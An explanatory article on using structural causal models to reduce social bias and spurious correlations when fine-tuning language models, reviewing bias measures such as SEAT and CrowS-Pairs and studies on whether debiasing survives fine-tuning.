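# Structural causal models for removing bias from language models during fine-tuning

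## What are a structural causal model and a biased language model?

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describe how each variable in a system is determined by its causes. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these models to predict what an action would do. In the 2020s, researchers in natural language processing began using them to keep language models from picking up unwanted associations, such as those between women and certain jobs, while learning a task.

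### Training a film-review classifier

A developer who wants a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative usually builds it in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a neural network trains on a very large body of unlabelled general text. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, is called a masked language model because it learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. GPT models are autoregressive, which means they predict each word from the words before it. After either kind of training, the network can turn a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects much of the sentence's grammar and meaning.

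The second stage is fine-tuning. The developer adds a small output layer to the pretrained network and continues training it on sentences that people have labelled positive or negative, often from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. For each sentence, the network outputs a probability that the review is positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Sentiment classification is the downstream task in this example. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) lists translation, summarisation and question answering as other downstream tasks, and places a further stage after fine-tuning in which developers align the model with human preferences.

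Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, not only in the new output layer, so it can also change the associations the model has learned, for better or worse.

### Stereotypes and shortcuts

"Bias" has two senses in this literature, one of which is social stereotyping. Wu and colleagues report that a user gave Meta's LLaMa3 the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended" and asked whom "he" meant. The model answered the physician. A recommendation is normally a reason to hire someone, so the secretary is the better reading. But "she" is used with secretaries more often than with physicians, and the model's answer followed that pattern.

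In the other sense, a biased model relies on a shortcut in its dataset. If enthusiastic reviewers in the training set tend to use exclamation marks, a classifier can score well by counting them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that diagnoses a disease from hospital notes and relies heavily on formatting markers, because hospitals differ both in their house style and in how often they see the disease. Its accuracy falls at hospitals outside the training set. Another example in the paper comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. In crowdsourced data for that task, negation words are associated with contradictions, a pattern that more natural text lacks.

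A classifier that relies on a stereotype can harm people in a way that one relying on exclamation marks does not, but the two problems have the same form. In both, an attribute of the text is correlated with the label in the training data without determining it, and the classifier comes to depend on that attribute. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats them together. Its opening example is a sentiment predictor whose output changes with the gender of a sentence's subject, and its next is a review in which "Mexican food" becomes "Indian food". The mathematics depends on where the attribute sits among the causes and effects, not on whether it is a pronoun or a punctuation mark. The paper leaves the analyst to judge, for each application, whether the attribute should matter.

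A shortcut exists only relative to a label, but a pretrained model can contain stereotypes before it is trained on any labeled data. A method that breaks the link between gender and the label may therefore not remove gender stereotypes from the model's representations.

### The causal vocabulary

The modern form of the structural causal model (SCM) dates from the mid-1990s and the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable gets an assignment, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) writes compactly in a form close to this:

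Xᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Paᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, meaning its direct causes, and Uᵢ stands for noise that is independent of the noise in every other equation. The sign ":=" marks a one-way assignment, in which the right side produces the left. Drawing an arrow from every parent to each of its children turns the equations into a graph.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) builds a small SCM for sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". One equation generates the noun phrase ("the pizza"), the linking phrase ("turned out to be") and the adjectives together. A second computes the topic from the noun phrase alone. A third computes the sentiment label from the linking phrase and the adjectives, so no arrow runs from the noun phrase to the label. By leaving out that arrow, Eisenstein claims that changing the dish while keeping the rest of the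 sentence fixed does not change the label.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into X. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, show that the equation and graph versions both rely on the idea that one mechanism can change without disturbing the others. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" in Eisenstein's sentence is an intervention on the noun phrase. Intervening differs from conditioning. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, with the usual causes of X still at work, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have if someone forced X to equal x in every case.

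A confounder is a common cause of two variables. In the hospital notes, the confounder is the hospital. It influences both the writing style and how common the diagnosis is, so style predicts diagnosis even though neither causes the other.

Such a common cause creates a backdoor path, which is a path in the graph between two variables that begins with an arrow pointing into the first. Feder and colleagues imagine a forum where posts carry a male icon by default, only experienced users change the icon to match their gender, and experienced users write better-liked posts. Posts with a female icon then get more likes even if readers ignore the icon, because experience affects both the icon and the likes (icon ← experience → likes). Comparing only posts by equally experienced writers blocks this path.

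A collider, by contrast, is a common effect of two variables. It creates no correlation between them by itself, but conditioning on it can. Veitch and colleagues suppose that the comedian Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. Even if genre and quality are unrelated across all films, a review that contains the word "Sandler" is then more likely to be positive if the film is a comedy. Data collection can create this kind of correlation too. For example, a training set might include only films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films reach that number only when they are excellent, while most romantic comedies reach it regardless of quality, then genre predicts score in the training set but possibly nowhere else.

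A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single case if something had been different. In an example Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook, someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads is no worse than calling tails as a policy, but given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you the $10,000. For a given text, the counterfactual X(z) is the version that would have existed if the attribute Z had been z and all else had been the same. For example, the SST-2 sentence "proves once again he hasn't lost his touch" becomes "proves once again she hasn't lost her touch". Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds such swapped copies to the training data. A swap only approximates the counterfactual, because an attribute may affect more of a text than its obvious markers. Feder and colleagues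 give the example of changing a text from American to British English, where "colors" clearly becomes "colours" but it is much less clear that "congress" should become "parliament".

### Seeing against doing, in numbers

Take 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive. Of the positive reviews 90% mention a woman, and of the negative ones 10% do.

| | Mentions a woman | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
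| Positive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Negative | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 reviews that mention a woman, 450 are positive, so P(positive | woman mentioned) = 0.9.

If we intervene by adding a mention of a woman to all 1,000 reviews and leave every verdict unchanged, 500 reviews are still positive, so P(positive | do(mention a woman)) = 0.5. The mention has no effect on the label, so the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.5 is spurious.

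The graph accounts for both numbers. Let C be the causal factor, the evaluative wording that settles the label Y, and let N be the non-causal factor, the mention of a woman. The path N ← C → Y is a backdoor path with C as the confounder. Each probability is an average over the possible wordings c, but with different weights:

P(positive | N = woman) = Σ P(positive | c) · P(c | N = woman) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

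P(positive | do(N = woman)) = Σ P(positive | c) · P(c) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

Seeing the mention changes the probability of each wording, but inserting it does not. Eisenstein's model gives the same pair of numbers for pizza and sushi when 90% of the pizza reviews are favourable and 90% of the sushi reviews are not, provided the words make the dish and the verdict unmistakable. He notes that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors' identities, though not independent of them, which is the situation in the table.

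The 0.5 depends on the assumed causal graph as well as the table. If reviewers had written kinder verdicts because a woman was in the film, the arrows would run N → C → Y and the intervention would give 0.9, even though all four counts could be the same. Pearl (2009) explains the basic rule in *Causal inference in statistics*. A joint distribution does not determine how it would change under new conditions, so every causal conclusion from observational data rests on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. Anyone who applies a causal method to a language model makes that assumption by drawing the graph.

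Ordinary fine-tuning learns the first number because the loss rewards any feature that helps to predict the training labels, and a mention of a woman shifts the odds towards "positive" by a factor of nine. A classifier that read every verdict perfectly would gain nothing from the mention, since N adds no information about Y once C is known, but real classifiers read imperfectly. For example, the wording of a lukewarm review might, as far as the classifier can tell, favour "negative" by four to one. If the classifier treats the mention as separate evidence, the odds of "positive" are nine to four (69%) when the review mentions a woman and one to thirty-six (about 3%) when it doesn't. In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) attribute this fault to ordinary training's reliance on the statistical dependence between sentences and labels, which ignores the condition Y ⫫ N | C, that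 the label is independent of the non-causal factor once the causal factor is fixed.

### How researchers measure social bias

Two tests supply most of the bias figures in this field. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, works on a model's vectors. It puts words into nearly empty sentences such as "This is Katie." and measures how close the resulting vectors lie to one another by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Let G₁ and G₂ be sentences about two groups, say with male and with female names, and let A and B be sentences about two concepts, say career and family. The association of one sentence g is

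s(g) = average cosine similarity of g to A − average cosine similarity of g to B

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over G₁ − mean of s over G₂) / standard deviation of s over G₁ and G₂ together.

If male names average 0.04, female names average −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, then d = 1.2. A d of zero means there is no difference between the groups, and the sign shows which group has the higher average. When the groups are the same size, d always lies between −2 and 2. On the test of names against career and family, May and colleagues obtained 1.74 for a simple average of older word vectors and 0.08 for BERT. They warn against concluding from the BERT result that the model is unbiased, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot establish its absence.

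Later papers refer to the tests by number. SEAT-6 pairs gender with career and family, SEAT-7 with math and the arts, and SEAT-8 with science and the arts. SEAT-3, 4 and 5 pair European American and African American names or terms with pleasant and unpleasant words. A "b" after the number marks a variant that swaps first names for group terms, or the reverse. Papers often report one average for the gender tests and another for the race tests, and closer to zero is better.

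CrowS-Pairs works on word probabilities instead. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, had crowdworkers in the United States write pairs of sentences that differ only in the words identifying a group, with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. The set has 1,508 pairs across nine kinds of bias, 262 of them about gender. The score of a sentence comes from hiding its shared words one at a time and adding up the log-probabilities that the model gives them:

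score = Σ log P(shared word | the other shared words, the group words)

For "John ran into his old football friend" and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" and "her", the sum covers only "ran", "into", "old", "football" and "friend". The names stay in the model's input, but the sum excludes them because "John" is a more common word than "Shaniqua" and would raise its sentence's score for that reason alone. The reported figure is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher. A model with no preference gets 50%. In 2020, the masked models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT got 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%. Nangia and colleagues designed the score for masked models, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can also apply the pairs to autoregressive ones.

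Both tests measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's representations or word probabilities. Extrinsic bias is bias in the decisions a model makes on a task. For example, the film-review classifier might give different verdicts on two reviews that differ only in "he" and "she", or make more errors on one group's texts. Nangia and colleagues favour measuring the model itself, so that developers can treat the problem at its source instead of separately in each application. This assumes that intrinsic bias contributes to extrinsic bias, and May and colleagues had already doubted that SEAT results would carry over to applications.

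### From graph to training penalty

The causal approach to fine-tuning starts with the graph. The developer draws how text, label and unwanted attribute come about, and reads off which dependence has to vanish: in the film-review example, any dependence of the prediction on N once C is fixed. Training then minimises a sum,

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows with the forbidden dependence and the number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will risk to remove it. The simplest penalty is the gap between the classifier's outputs for a review and for its gender-swapped copy. Veitch and colleagues instead derive from the graph a statistical independence that ordinary data can reveal, which spares the developer from writing copies at all. Zhou and colleagues brought the programme to social stereotypes in pretrained models, with a penalty meant to enforce Y ⫫ N | C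 during the same training run that teaches the model its task.

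## Does bias return when a debiased model is fine-tuned?

Before 2023, most work on bias in language models focused on the pretrained model. Researchers removed its stereotypes, checked the result with a test such as SEAT, and left fine-tuning to whoever used the model next. If the stereotypes return during fine-tuning, the earlier work is wasted and it is better to intervene at that stage. Whether they return depends a good deal on the task.

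### Seven debiased versions of BERT

Zhou and colleagues applied seven existing debiasing methods to BERT and measured its average gender SEAT score before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning tasks were SST-2, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question). Two of the methods, CDA and dropout, use further pretraining, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during it. Context-Debias, Auto-Debias and MABEL adjust the weights with a loss that favours equal treatment of the groups. Sent-Debias and FairFil correct the sentence vectors without changing the weights.

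| Version of BERT | Before | After SST-2 | After CoLA | After QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| CDA | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Dropout | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Context-Debias | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Auto-Debias | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| MABEL | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| FairFil | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

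The evidence that bias returns comes mainly from Auto-Debias and CDA, whose scores on SST-2 rise from 0.14 to 0.38 and from 0.25 to 0.47. Both finish above untreated BERT, so a developer who debiased the model first would have ended up with a more biased model than one who did nothing. The scores for Context-Debias and Sent-Debias fall instead. The fall for Context-Debias (0.53 to 0.43) means little, because by this measure the method had made BERT more biased to begin with. Sent-Debias is a real exception. It starts below untreated BERT, improves further on SST-2 and CoLA, and ends above untreated BERT only on CoLA (0.22 against 0.18).

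In the table's first row, fine-tuning on film reviews lowered untreated BERT's bias score from 0.35 to 0.29, and fine-tuning on CoLA lowered it further. Two other untreated models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, improved on every task, with RoBERTa falling from 0.67 to 0.41 on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning by itself mostly reduces bias, and that the extra bias appears when fine-tuning follows a debiasing step. The increase can't be explained simply by stereotypes in the reviews that any model trained on them absorbs, because the same reviews lowered one model's score and raised another's. The table supports a narrower claim, that some debiasing methods make changes too fragile to survive further training.

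Even the narrower claim fits the SST-2 results better than the QNLI results. On QNLI, all eight scores rise by 0.02 to 0.13, and the ranking hardly changes. Auto-Debias scores 0.21 below untreated BERT before fine-tuning and 0.13 below it afterward, so more than half of its benefit remains.

The race results look more like a simple return of bias. After fine-tuning on SST-2, untreated BERT's race score rose from 0.23 to 0.30 and the Auto-Debias version's rose from 0.18 to 0.31, which left the two about equal. But the untreated model's race score fell after fine-tuning on CoLA and QNLI.

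There are also reasons to doubt the exact sizes. The CDA and dropout versions reached only about 81% accuracy on SST-2, against 92.7% for untreated BERT, which suggests that something went wrong in those runs. For Auto-Debias, bias measured by SEAT nearly tripled, but the CrowS-Pairs score moved from 54.92% to 44.96%, which is almost the same distance from 50% on the other side.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

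SEAT and CrowS-Pairs measure intrinsic bias, which may be a poor guide to extrinsic bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, 2022) looked at the classifier's decisions instead. They coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes absorbed in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is true, changing the pretrained model's bias should change the classifier's bias.

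Their main task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The dataset has over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, with the pronouns deleted from the text. For each occupation they computed the share of people whose job the classifier got right (the true positive rate, TPR) and divided the figure for she/her biographies by the figure for he/him ones:

TPB = TPR(she/her) / TPR(he/him)

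A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The measure for the pretrained model was how much more likely it was to predict "she" than "he" in templates such as "[pronoun] is a surgeon", after correcting for each pronoun's baseline probability.

They then altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. One alteration was Sent-Debias, which finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in the vector space along which gendered words differ and subtracts them from each word vector h:

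h′ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Standard debiasing sets γ to 1, and Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50. Changing γ shifted the pretrained model's bias as intended, but at every setting the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. Across occupations, the classifier's biases at γ = 50 correlated at 0.96 with those of the unmodified model.

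A more drastic test skipped pretraining. After fine-tuning on the biographies, a randomly initialised network had biases that correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained version. The network started with no stereotypes, so it can only have learned these biases from the biographies.

A regression put rough sizes on the two sources:

log TPB = β₀ + β₁ · (pretrained bias) + β₂ · (share of she/her biographies in the occupation) + controls

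A 10% increase in the share of she/her biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. Reducing the pretrained bias by 0.3, about what debiasing achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of 0.5%. Pretrained and final bias correlated at 0.43, but mostly because web text and online biographies come from the same culture, a confounder that gives both the same stereotypes. Steed and colleagues also repeated the pronoun test on the fine-tuned models, and again the fine-tuning data explained nearly all of the link with the starting bias.

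Pretraining still had some influence. On a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia talk pages, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned any of 50 identity terms such as "gay". RoBERTa's pattern of false alarms barely changed (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93), and it classified the single word "gay" as toxic. After the same deletions, a network without pretraining showed a pattern unrelated to the original (a correlation of 0.09). So removing a bias from only the fine-tuning data or only the pretrained model does not help much if the other still has it.

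Re-sampling the data so that each occupation had equal numbers of he/him and she/her biographies also left the classifier's biases almost unchanged (0.94). Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same with BERT, but they reduced bias for every occupation by deleting gendered words from the biographies. They searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose vectors lie close to "he" or "she", checked by hand that the words were gendered, and deleted the top 75. A balanced dataset still contains words like "mother", which the classifier can use in place of the missing pronoun, so which words are removed matters much more than how many biographies each group has. They claim in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a large effect, but the re-sampling experiment contradicts that.

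### Mitigation that carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful result than Steed and colleagues did two years later. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, they also started from RoBERTa, but debiased it while training it on a labelled task. They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the rest on a new task without further steps to limit bias.

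For hate-speech detection, the bias was a tendency to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". Their remedy penalises the model in proportion to how much its prediction changes when an identity word w disappears from the text x:

loss = task loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where φ(w, x) is that change. They scored the final models on 77,000 template sentences by adding up, over the identity words, the gap between each word's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. Lower is better.

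| How they trained the model | One half of Gab, then the other | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final task only, no mitigation | 21.50 | 20.01 | 11.51 |
| Both tasks, no mitigation | 17.67 | 14.00 | 8.26 |
| Both tasks, mitigation in the earlier one | 10.02 | 12.23 | 6.86 |
| Final task only, with mitigation | 4.82 | 4.20 | 3.80 |

(Gab and Stormfront are collections of posts from two internet forums.)

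The effect of mitigation clearly lasts when the later data resemble the earlier data, as in the first column. The evidence for transfer between forums is weaker than the main claim suggests. Most of the improvement there comes from training on an additional dataset, with or without mitigation, and the further improvement from 14.00 to 12.23 is smaller than the variation between runs. Mitigating bias in the final task works much better than any other approach, which is an early argument for joint training.

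Joint training was not always better, though. On a set of tweets, mitigating bias during the final task slightly worsened the treatment of African American English, while mitigating it in an earlier task improved it. When the final task was identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the model with earlier mitigation ended up more biased than one trained on that task alone (a gap of 9.27 versus 8.04). Trying to reduce several kinds of bias in one earlier stage gave unstable results.

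The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Sent-Debias removes a direction from word vectors without reference to any task, and a classifier that is more accurate with gender information can recover that information from other words. Jin and colleagues instead trained the model not to rely on identity words when judging whether a post is hateful, then had it judge another set of posts. They also found that the model's reliance on these words had a small gradient after this training, so the first steps of fine-tuning barely changed it. Steed and colleagues consider the earlier result compatible with theirs because in both studies a round of fine-tuning overwrote what the pretrained model had learned.

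### Freezing the remedy

If further training undoes debiasing, one crude way to protect it is to freeze the whole encoder and train only a new output layer. Jin and colleagues tried this in three transfers. Bias fell in one and rose in the other two, and accuracy dropped in all three. They suspect that a frozen encoder is too inflexible, so the model relies on simple, spurious cues.

*PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) freezes much less of the model during task training. Its method is the most serious rival to debiasing during task training, because a developer could train a debiasing module once and reuse it. The method draws on parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition. This addition can be a few extra layers (adapters), a low-rank matrix added to the existing weights (LoRA), or a few learned vectors placed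 in front of the input (prompt tuning). Agarwal and colleagues first train such a module on gender-swapped text while keeping BERT fixed. They then freeze the module and train BERT on the task.

On the occupation task, ordinary fine-tuning left an average gap of 13.05 points between the true positive rates for men and women. Debiasing all of BERT's weights before fine-tuning barely reduced the gap, to 12.86, which agrees with Steed and colleagues' findings. The frozen prompt vectors reduced it to 11.98, but a frozen adapter gave 13.22 and frozen LoRA 13.67, both worse than no debiasing. In hate-speech detection, the frozen modules cut the racial gap in false alarms on the dataset's own posts from 1.01 to between 0.54 and 0.78, with some loss of accuracy. On template sentences, the gap was only 0.01 to begin with, and none of the modules improved it.

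Even when the module's weights are frozen, the rest of the network keeps learning from labels that correlate with gender, and it can learn to compensate for whatever the module does. The best module achieved a reduction of about one point in thirteen, which is weak evidence that the remedy works. The evidence for reusing modules was also mixed. When transferred to a natural language inference task, the prompt vectors raised the share of correctly neutral answers on a gender test from 0.02 to 0.21, while the other modules changed nothing.

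### Large generative models

All the experiments so far used older, smaller models. BERT has about 110 million parameters, and RoBERTa is of similar size. Developers now mostly adapt generative models that are many times larger, through instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses) or by writing a prompt. Work on the older models continues. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) starts from the premise that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies bias in BERT, and proposes a different training objective to counter it. For generative models, recent evidence suggests that the bias was never removed in the first place.

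In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure of bias before and after adaptation. They suspected that earlier studies had found weak transfer partly because those studies used different measures before and after. Each test sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, and the model picks the occupation the pronoun refers to. Its bias for an occupation is the difference between how often it picks that occupation for "he" and for "she". Across 40 occupations, the biases in the models' raw word probabilities correlated at 0.94 or more with those in their prompted answers, for Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

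Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it would be surprising if it removed much bias. Their comparison of base models with instruction-tuned versions bears more directly on fine-tuning. The correlation between the two versions' biases was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, with the same occupations still tied to the same genders. Correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the bias, however, which did shrink slightly. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% for Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% for Falcon.

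In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked bias from the start of training, using more than 780 saved snapshots of models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. The preference then stayed roughly level through instruction tuning and two later stages, with small shifts in some kinds of bias.

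They also looked inside models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", they added noise to the vector for "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference for "lazy" over "diligent". Then they restored the original internal state at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back. The restored state worked about equally well when they moved it from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, or the reverse. Later training had evidently left the representation behind the stereotype in place. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also reports that its debiasing carries over between variants of a model, and interprets this as a sign that bias forms during pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

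Yahia and colleagues show that ordinary post-training does not change a model's stereotypes, and they conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results do not quite establish this, because that post-training was not designed to change the probability a model assigns to stereotyped sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy. A loss that targets the stereotype might still work during post-training.

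The nearest modern equivalent of fine-tuning a debiased BERT is fine-tuning a chat model that its developer has already trained to behave well. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues fine-tuned four such models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, using four PEFT methods, and tested 235 resulting versions on questions that invite stereotyped answers. Fairness improved in some versions and worsened in others. It was fairly stable in Llama and varied most in Mistral, and it often declined for one group even when the average was good. LoRA disturbed fairness less than prompt tuning did, the opposite of the ranking in PEFTDebias on the occupation task. This reversal is less surprising given that the prompt vectors in PEFTDebias contained the debiasing and stayed frozen, whereas here they were trained on the new data.

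Fine-tuning can also improve accuracy without reducing fairness. *mFARM* (2025) reports that LoRA training on two clinical decisions, emergency triage and opioid prescribing, raised the accuracy of every model tested, while fairness stayed steady for triage and improved slightly for opioid prescribing. The base models were easy to improve on, since many gave the same answer to nearly every patient.

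### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether gender helps to predict the labels in the new task. In the biographies it does, so fine-tuning teaches the association to any model, even one that has never seen a stereotype, and debiasing beforehand cannot prevent this. In QNLI, gender presumably does almost nothing to predict the right answer, so training doesn't particularly favor restoring an association or keeping it out, and the SEAT scores moved by 0.13 at most. Such shifts can be larger, though. Taraghi and colleagues found that training on even harmless conversations could alter a model's fairness substantially. SST-2 is harder to explain because Zhou and colleagues did not report how strongly gender and sentiment are associated in its reviews. The jump for Auto-Debias could come from the data or from a fragile debiasing method, and the fall for untreated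 BERT makes a fragile method somewhat more likely.

The same question helps explain why Steed and colleagues trace bias to the fine-tuning data while Yahia and colleagues trace it to pretraining. Both can be right, because they tested different models in different ways. Steed and colleagues trained small models on a large labelled dataset full of the stereotype in question and counted wrong decisions. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences, and those models' later training was mostly about other things. None of these studies connects the two results by debiasing a large generative model, fine-tuning it on a task where gender predicts the label, and measuring its decisions.

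Until someone does, the case for debiasing during fine-tuning is strongest for tasks like the biographies, where using gender lowers the training loss however little bias the model had at the start. A penalty added to that loss can at least offset the reduction.

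## By what causal routes does bias reach a fine-tuned model?

When a fine-tuned classifier rates films starring women more favorably, the bias may come from the training labels, the pretrained weights, or one part of the network. Each source requires a different fix. Researchers make the suspected source explicit by drawing a causal graph with the bias as an effect, then looking for an arrow to remove. Their graphs differ considerably, partly because some show how the data was generated and others show the model.

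### Bias from the fine-tuning data

Zhou and colleagues draw a graph of the data. A sentence X is a mixture of a causal factor C and a non-causal factor N, which do not overlap, and C alone determines the label Y:

C → X ← N,  C → Y,  C ⇠⇢ N

The dashed arrow means that C and N depend on each other in some unspecified way. The dataset contains only X and Y, so the training method has to infer C and N. Which words belong to which factor depends on the task. In sentiment classification, adjectives such as "good" are causal and pronouns are not. When the task is to find whom a pronoun refers to, pronouns may be causal and adjectives non-causal.

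If C influences N, the graph contains the backdoor path N ← C → Y from the film-review example. Zhou and colleagues think stereotypes re-enter a debiased model along this path.

Holding C fixed closes the path. In the structural causal model, Y := f(C, U), where the noise U is independent of all the other noise. Once C equals c, the label is f(c, U), which varies only with U. N carries no information about U, so

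P(Y | C = c, N = n) = P(Y | C = c),

which is the condition Y ⫫ N | C. The graph also contains the path N → X ← C → Y, but that path runs through C too, so holding C fixed blocks it even for someone who has read the whole sentence.

This derivation never used the direction of the dashed arrow. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues list four possibilities: C and N are independent, C causes N, N causes C, or a third variable V causes both. The condition holds in all four. The effect of an intervention on N is a separate matter, because

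P(Y | do(N = n)) = Σ P(Y | c) · P(c | do(N = n)),

and this changes with n if setting N changes C. The earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, in which 90% of those mentioning a woman were positive, shows the difference:

| Link | How it might arise | P(positive given a mention) | P(positive, do(mention)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mentions of women fall at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C → N | Critics who like a film go on to name its leading actress | 0.9 | 0.5 |
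| N → C | Critics write more kindly because a film stars a woman | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| N ← V → C | One genre has both more female leads and kinder reviews | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When N causes C, C is a mediator between N and Y, not a confounder, and there is no backdoor path. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless assume throughout that intervening on N doesn't change the label, citing the principle that causal mechanisms are independent of one another. Under that principle, intervening on N doesn't change how C determines Y, but it can still change Y by changing C.

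Their graph and its four cases closely match those in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper about classifying structures such as molecules. Wu and colleagues prove that intervening on the non-causal part leaves the label unchanged in three of the cases, and they exclude the fourth, in which the non-causal part influences the causal one. Their training method penalises a predictor whose average loss varies between interventions, and Causal-Debias uses a penalty of the same form. In the excluded case, this penalty can apply even to a perfect predictor. Suppose the best possible loss is 0.1 on clear verdicts and 0.6 on mixed ones, and mentioning a woman raises the share of clear verdicts from 20% to 80%. The average loss then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the penalty applies even if the predictor used only C.

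The mistake probably does little harm in practice, because Causal-Debias edits finished sentences. Changing "he" to "she" in a review leaves the evaluative words in place, which amounts to setting N while holding C fixed. By the derivation above, the label then stays the same in all four cases. Such editing cannot remove prejudice in the evaluative words themselves. If critics use harsher words about films starring women, a model that uses only those words satisfies Y ⫫ N | C and still scores the films lower. Whether those lower scores count as bias is a judgment about fairness rather than causation.

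Another problem with using the condition as a training target is that the true factors satisfy it by assumption, so requiring it of them adds no constraint. Wu and colleagues avoid this by applying it to the model's own estimates: given the part of the input that the model has picked out as causal, the rest must add no information about the label. This stops the model from leaving out a verdict word, but not from including a pronoun along with the verdict words, which is the mistake that matters for stereotypes. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the smallest causal part that satisfies the condition, and in their experiments they fix its size.

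All of this depends on C being the only cause of the label. Annotators usually assign the labels, and if they label reviews about women more harshly than the wording warrants, there is an arrow N → Y that holding C fixed does not block. *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2022) starts from a different graph, in which an unobserved confounder influences both the text and its label. If the confounder influences N, the path from N to Y bypasses C and the condition fails. A developer could check for either fault by having people mark the evaluative words in a sample, then comparing the labels of sentences that make the same evaluation but mention different groups.

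### Bias that the model brings with it

The graph of Zhou and colleagues has no variable for the pretrained model, so it cannot represent a stereotype already in the weights before fine-tuning. Gui and Ji (2025) add such a variable in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*. They study logical reasoning rather than social stereotypes, but the same graph would suit a model that associates jobs with genders.

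They begin with the text from which a model learns:

E → X ← S → Y

X is a prompt and Y is the answer, including the reasoning steps. E is the subject matter, and S is the underlying logical structure. One prompt gives the probability that an alarm rings when the husband has set it (51%) and when he hasn't (42%), and asks whether his setting it makes ringing more likely. The husband and the alarm belong to E, while the causal relations and the type of question belong to S. The answer would be the same if the prompt were about something else.

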